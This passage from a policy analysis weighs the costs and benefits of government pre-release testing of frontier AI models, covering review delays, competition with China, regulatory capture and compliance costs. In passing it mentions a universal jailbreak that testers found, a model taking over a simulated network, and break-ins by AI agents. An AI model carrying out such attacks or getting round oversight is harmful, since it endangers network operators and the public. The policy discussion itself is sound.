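| Takes up skilled staff | The developer and the agency, which compete for the same few specialists |
| Gives secrets and model weights more ways to leak | The developer, and everyone else if the leaked model is dangerous |
| Drives customers to a rival if a review drags on | The developer loses and the rival gains |
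| Gives warning of a dangerous ability | People who run networks, hospitals and other likely targets |
| Leads to repairs before release | Users and potential victims, and the developer, which avoids a recall |
| May increase public trust | The whole industry, including companies that test badly |

Most of the benefits of testing go to people outside the company, so a developer that considers only its own interests will test too little. But delay also harms the public. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British AI regulation, points out that competition may leave most of the economic value of frontier AI with its users. The law firm Fenwick warned that the American 30-day review could delay new capabilities for businesses that build on frontier models (Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*).

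### How long a 30-day review really takes

On 18 November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, said Google was continuing to speed up its releases. If the four models had been evenly spaced, one would have been ready about every 16 days. Suppose the government reviewed them for 30 days each before release:

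| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 | Total delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ready | Day 0 | Day 16 | Day 33 | Day 49 | – |
| Released, with one review at a time | Day 30 | Day 60 | Day 90 | Day 120 | 202 days |
| Released, with overlapping reviews | Day 30 | Day 46 | Day 63 | Day 79 | 120 days |
| Released, with only Model 1 reviewed | Day 30 | Day 30 | Day 33 | Day 49 | 44 days |

If the agency reviews one model at a time, a queue forms and each model waits about two weeks longer than the one before. The agency would usually need two teams to overlap its reviews. Each model would then reach the public a month late, but new models would come out as often as before.

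The last row shows the case where all four models have similar abilities, so the government reviews only the first. Model 2 still can't be released for two weeks, because releasing it earlier would put the same untested abilities on the market.

These figures are close to a worst case. A developer could submit a nearly finished model for review while still running its own tests, and the review might add little or no delay. Google's pace was also unusual. Fortune (2026) counted four small Flash models released in 106 days, or one about every 35 days, which is just slow enough to avoid a queue.

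Reviewing only the first model at each level of ability saves the most time, but agencies would need a way to tell when a model reaches a new level. A later model may also have weaker safeguards without being more capable. Agencies could therefore run a short automated test on every model and fully review only those with clearly higher scores or altered safeguards. A useful first check need not take weeks, since GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over UK AISI's hardest simulated network.

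### Would review hand the lead to China?

The argument goes as follows:

1. American developers are only a few months ahead of Chinese ones.
2. A review delays American models but not Chinese ones.
3. The country with the better models gains military advantages and foreign customers.
4. Even a short review therefore gives away more than it protects.

President Trump postponed an earlier signing ceremony for a similar policy because he feared it could weaken America's technological lead, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump signs an executive order to vet top AI models* (2026). Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warned that the June restrictions could help Chinese companies develop competing models and sell them abroad.

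The claim that the lead is short is well supported. Ferren's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War* cites estimates of three to eight months, which roughly agree with CAISI's. A 30-day delay would be between an eighth and a third of that lead.

A review delays a model's release, but the developer can keep training its next model in the meantime. If month-long reviews overlap, American releases move back by one month in total, not by another month for each model. Chinese developers also have to wait for officials to accept a filing before they launch a service to the public. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the belief that a country must give up protective measures to stay competitive.

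Ferren's concern is harder to answer. He thinks the United States has a limited time to repair its software before China has equally strong hacking models, and that as many defenders as possible should have the best tools, even if some attackers get them too. Withholding a model for a month would use up some of that time. This is a strong reason to give defenders early access, but a much weaker reason to skip the tests, because a lead of several months leaves time for a one-month review.

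### Would rules entrench the largest companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. He described the requirements as "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). If a test costs about the same for every company, it takes a larger share of a small company's budget. Some small companies will then give up, leaving the large ones with less competition, so on this view it is suspicious when a large company asks for rules.

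The available figures support the point about fixed costs. The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated that complying with a strict draft of the Act would cost the developer of a general-purpose model about €0.8 million if the model was trained with 10^24 operations and €1.4 million if it was trained with 10^26. These costs were 1.34% of the total investment in the smaller model and 0.07% for the larger one, a share about 19 times as large for the smaller model.

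The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, had a similar effect. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reviews studies that found modest overall costs, including a 2.1% fall in technology companies' profits. But the costs fell mainly on small firms, and large firms gained from the resulting concentration.

Legislators can answer this by exempting small developers, as California and New York have done. Sacks also objected that Amodei's plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use, but a threshold based on computing power would exempt most of them. For frontier developers, computing power is a far bigger barrier than compliance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites estimates that a 2026 training programme costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A start-up that can raise that much can probably afford another one or two million for testing.

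Exemptions are risky because some small models are dangerous. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates worry especially about models that people can download and strip of their protections. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which uses an economic model, warns that shifting every requirement to the businesses that adapt AI models might burden "the little guy" and reduce the use of AI.

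Sacks may be right that some rules would benefit large developers, but those rules could still be worth having. His charge is most useful as a reason to check each clause for requirements that only a large company could meet. Voluntary arrangements need the same check, since officials explained the secret August framework to selected companies first.

### Does voluntary sharing already do the job?

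Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argued in May that it does. Loesel is an analyst at the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. His case has three premises:

- Leading developers already give CAISI their models before release.
- A few weeks of early access lets the government find threats and coordinate a response, without any new law.
- If companies need official approval, the government can demand concessions that have nothing to do with safety.

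Loesel supports the last premise with the example of China, whose registry of algorithms began in 2022 as a light requirement. Regulators there gradually started to withhold approval until they were satisfied with a model's safety and ideology. He fears that an American agency might first ask for protections against cyberattacks and eventually ask why a model disagrees with federal policy.

Voluntary testing has led to repairs, such as OpenAI's quick fixes to ChatGPT Agent. But companies cooperate most readily when testing requires little of them, and they can stop cooperating. Anthropic declined to give UK AISI early access to Mythos 5.1. VandeHei and Allen report that Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, now says "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

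Events also undermined Loesel's hope that a voluntary system would keep officials from demanding concessions. Within two months of his article, the government had used export controls rather than a testing law to get promises from Anthropic about future releases.

Loesel's argument is much stronger against compulsory approval than against compulsory testing. Under the EU's rules, a developer has to test its model but does not need permission to release it. Amodei's proposal gives the government more power, including the power to block a release, but limits that power to four risks (cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three). It also calls for protection against political favouritism. A court would have to enforce those limits, or officials could stretch them in the way Loesel fears.

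### Do clear rules help business more than improvised intervention?

The argument for clear rules starts from June 2026, when the US government intervened without a published procedure. If officials will step in anyway when a model alarms them, companies are better off knowing what triggers an intervention, what deadlines apply and how to appeal. They can then plan launches that their customers can rely on.

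Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said there was a "real need for a formal process" to replace one-off decisions, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026). Some companies were afraid to ask what the policy was because officials might respond with export controls. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that the government should be able to stop truly dangerous models but had created the worst version of licensing, because it acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

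The best reply is that a clear rule can still be a bad one. Amodei says Anthropic at first supported only transparency laws because nobody knew exactly how the risks would appear, and detailed rules might have missed the real dangers. The EU wrote its code of practice partly to make the law clearer, but the Computer & Communications Industry Association still called it a "disproportionate burden", as IPWatchdog's *EU Publishes Code of Practice* (2025) reported. New rules also may not replace existing powers. The FRONTIER Act, for instance, would leave export controls available for other purposes.

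The argument depends on what would happen without rules. A company has little reason to welcome even a well-written law if it expects officials to leave it alone, but few leading American developers could safely expect that after June 2026.

### What compliance costs

Besides The Future Society's figures, there are a few rough estimates of the cost of AI rules. Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025) examines a reporting rule the Commerce Department proposed under President Biden. His *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* estimates the cost of the original RAISE bill, which was stricter than the final law. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) collects some of the higher European figures.

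| Source | Estimate | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The Future Society | €0.8–1.4 million per model | It wanted stricter rules, and the draft it costed differs from the final Act |
| Rinehart, on the Commerce rule | 333 hours a year per company | This is the official figure, and industry groups called it much too low |
| Rinehart, on the RAISE bill | 1,070–2,810 hours in the first year | He got it by asking language models |
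| *Red Teaming AI Policy* | Up to €400,000, or 17% on top of development costs | These are maximums for some systems, and not specific to frontier models |

Even the highest estimate for the RAISE bill, 2,810 hours, would cost $562,000 at an assumed $200 an hour, or about 0.6% of a $100 million training run for a frontier model. But official estimates of paperwork are often unreliable. Rinehart cites a 2018 government audit that found one estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

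None of these figures includes the cost of waiting. Suppose a new model would add $5 billion a year to its developer's sales. A 30-day delay would put off about

$5 billion × 30/365 ≈ $410 million

in revenue, hundreds of times as much as The Future Society's highest figure. The developer would lose only part of this if customers waited, but a rival's launch could make the loss permanent. Lawmakers who want to keep costs down should therefore worry more about the length of a review than about the number of forms.

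### What the shutdown cost and what testing has fixed

Customers lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for more than two weeks during the June shutdown, and nobody appears to have measured how much work they lost. Ferren wrote that the shutdown caused widespread uncertainty in the cybersecurity market. It also damaged trust abroad. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly told other G7 leaders that the shutdown showed the danger of relying on American models.

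The lasting financial damage to Anthropic looks small. FutureSearch's *How the Claude Fable Ban Shifts the Anthropic IPO and Valuation Forecast* (2026) predicted a stock market listing in late 2026 at a value of about $1.1 trillion, and the shutdown barely changed that central forecast. The shutdown made very bad outcomes more likely, but most of that effect disappeared when the government lifted the controls. Anthropic priced its shares on 18 November, about four weeks earlier than the middle of FutureSearch's forecast. However, Anthropic is only one company and had unusually strong demand. A smaller developer might not have survived a similar interruption so easily.

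The shutdown led to a repair, but Amazon's researchers had found the weakness, so the episode is better evidence for government pressure than for government testing. The flaws that CAISI found in ChatGPT Agent and the universal jailbreak that UK AISI found in GPT-5.5 are stronger evidence for testing.

These cases show that government testers can find serious problems that developers have missed, but not how often this happens. CAISI has not said how many of its evaluations led to a fix, and the developers might have found some of the flaws themselves. Nobody can yet calculate the benefit of an average review or compare it with the harm from a month's delay.

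### What companies and the public want

AI companies' positions changed considerably during 2026. In May, OpenAI reportedly supported government vetting, while Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had reservations, according to a Politico report relayed by the Miami Herald. In September, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Such statements are easy to make, and a company may want a slowdown mainly for its rivals. Anthropic's decision to postpone the first stage of training its next model by six weeks is better evidence of sincerity, because the delay requires the company to give something up.

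Polls in autumn 2026 found strong public support for caution. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China.

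In a Quinnipiac University poll of 1,202 adults, 81% thought safety should come before innovation, according to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026). But 69% also thought it important to stay ahead of China, and the poll did not show which they would choose. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development, not stop it.

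These surveys came soon after highly publicised break-ins by AI agents, which probably increased people's concern. They are good evidence that the public would accept some delay for safety, but give little indication of whether it would prefer a 30-day review to a 90-day one, or a licensing requirement to a testing requirement.

### Design choices that reduce the cost

| Design choice | Has anyone tried it? | Main drawback |
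|---|---|---|
| Thresholds that spare small developers | Yes, in the EU, South Korea and several US states | A small model can still be dangerous |
| Fixed deadlines for review | Partly, in the US voluntary review | Testers may run out of time |
| Staged release to defenders | Yes, in Project Glasswing and with GPT-5.6 | Everyone else waits, and early access can leak |
| Protection of trade secrets | Yes, in California and elsewhere | The public learns less |
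| Expiry dates | Hardly, for frontier testing rules | Companies cannot be sure what comes next |

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what officials can measure. A single threshold can distort companies' decisions, because a company just below it has a reason to stay there. If duties are added in stages, as the FRONTIER Act would do, a company takes on fewer new duties at each threshold.

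Deadlines limit delay, the most expensive part of a review. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that the White House cut its proposed review period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the June order. But the 30-day limit does not cover the wait for public release.

A firmer deadline would also specify what happens if officials miss it. Under American merger law, companies planning a large merger usually wait 30 days and may then go ahead unless the authorities ask for more information. A similar rule for AI models would let developers go ahead if officials did not respond in time, though officials could still delay them by asking for more information than they need.

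Ferren considers Project Glasswing, a staged release, a strong start, but he doubts that companies with shareholders to satisfy will keep paying for defenders' access, and he wants the government to help fund it. He also mentions reports that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models. Including more partners would help more defenders but make unauthorised access more likely.

To protect trade secrets, California exempts the incident reports it receives under SB 53 from its public-records law. The state instead publishes annual summaries that do not identify companies, according to Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). This makes honest reporting less risky for developers, although customers cannot tell from the summaries which company had an incident. The state still has to store the reports securely, because the exemption does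 not stop hackers from stealing them.

An expiry date would make legislators reconsider a rule they wrote for older models. In Congress, the draft Great American AI Act includes an expiry date for its override of state laws, and the FRONTIER Act includes one for orders against particular models. Expiry dates do not guarantee a serious review, since legislators can renew a law at the last minute. They work better if the law also requires agencies to publish, well before the deadline, how many models they tested, how long each review took and what the developers fixed as a result.
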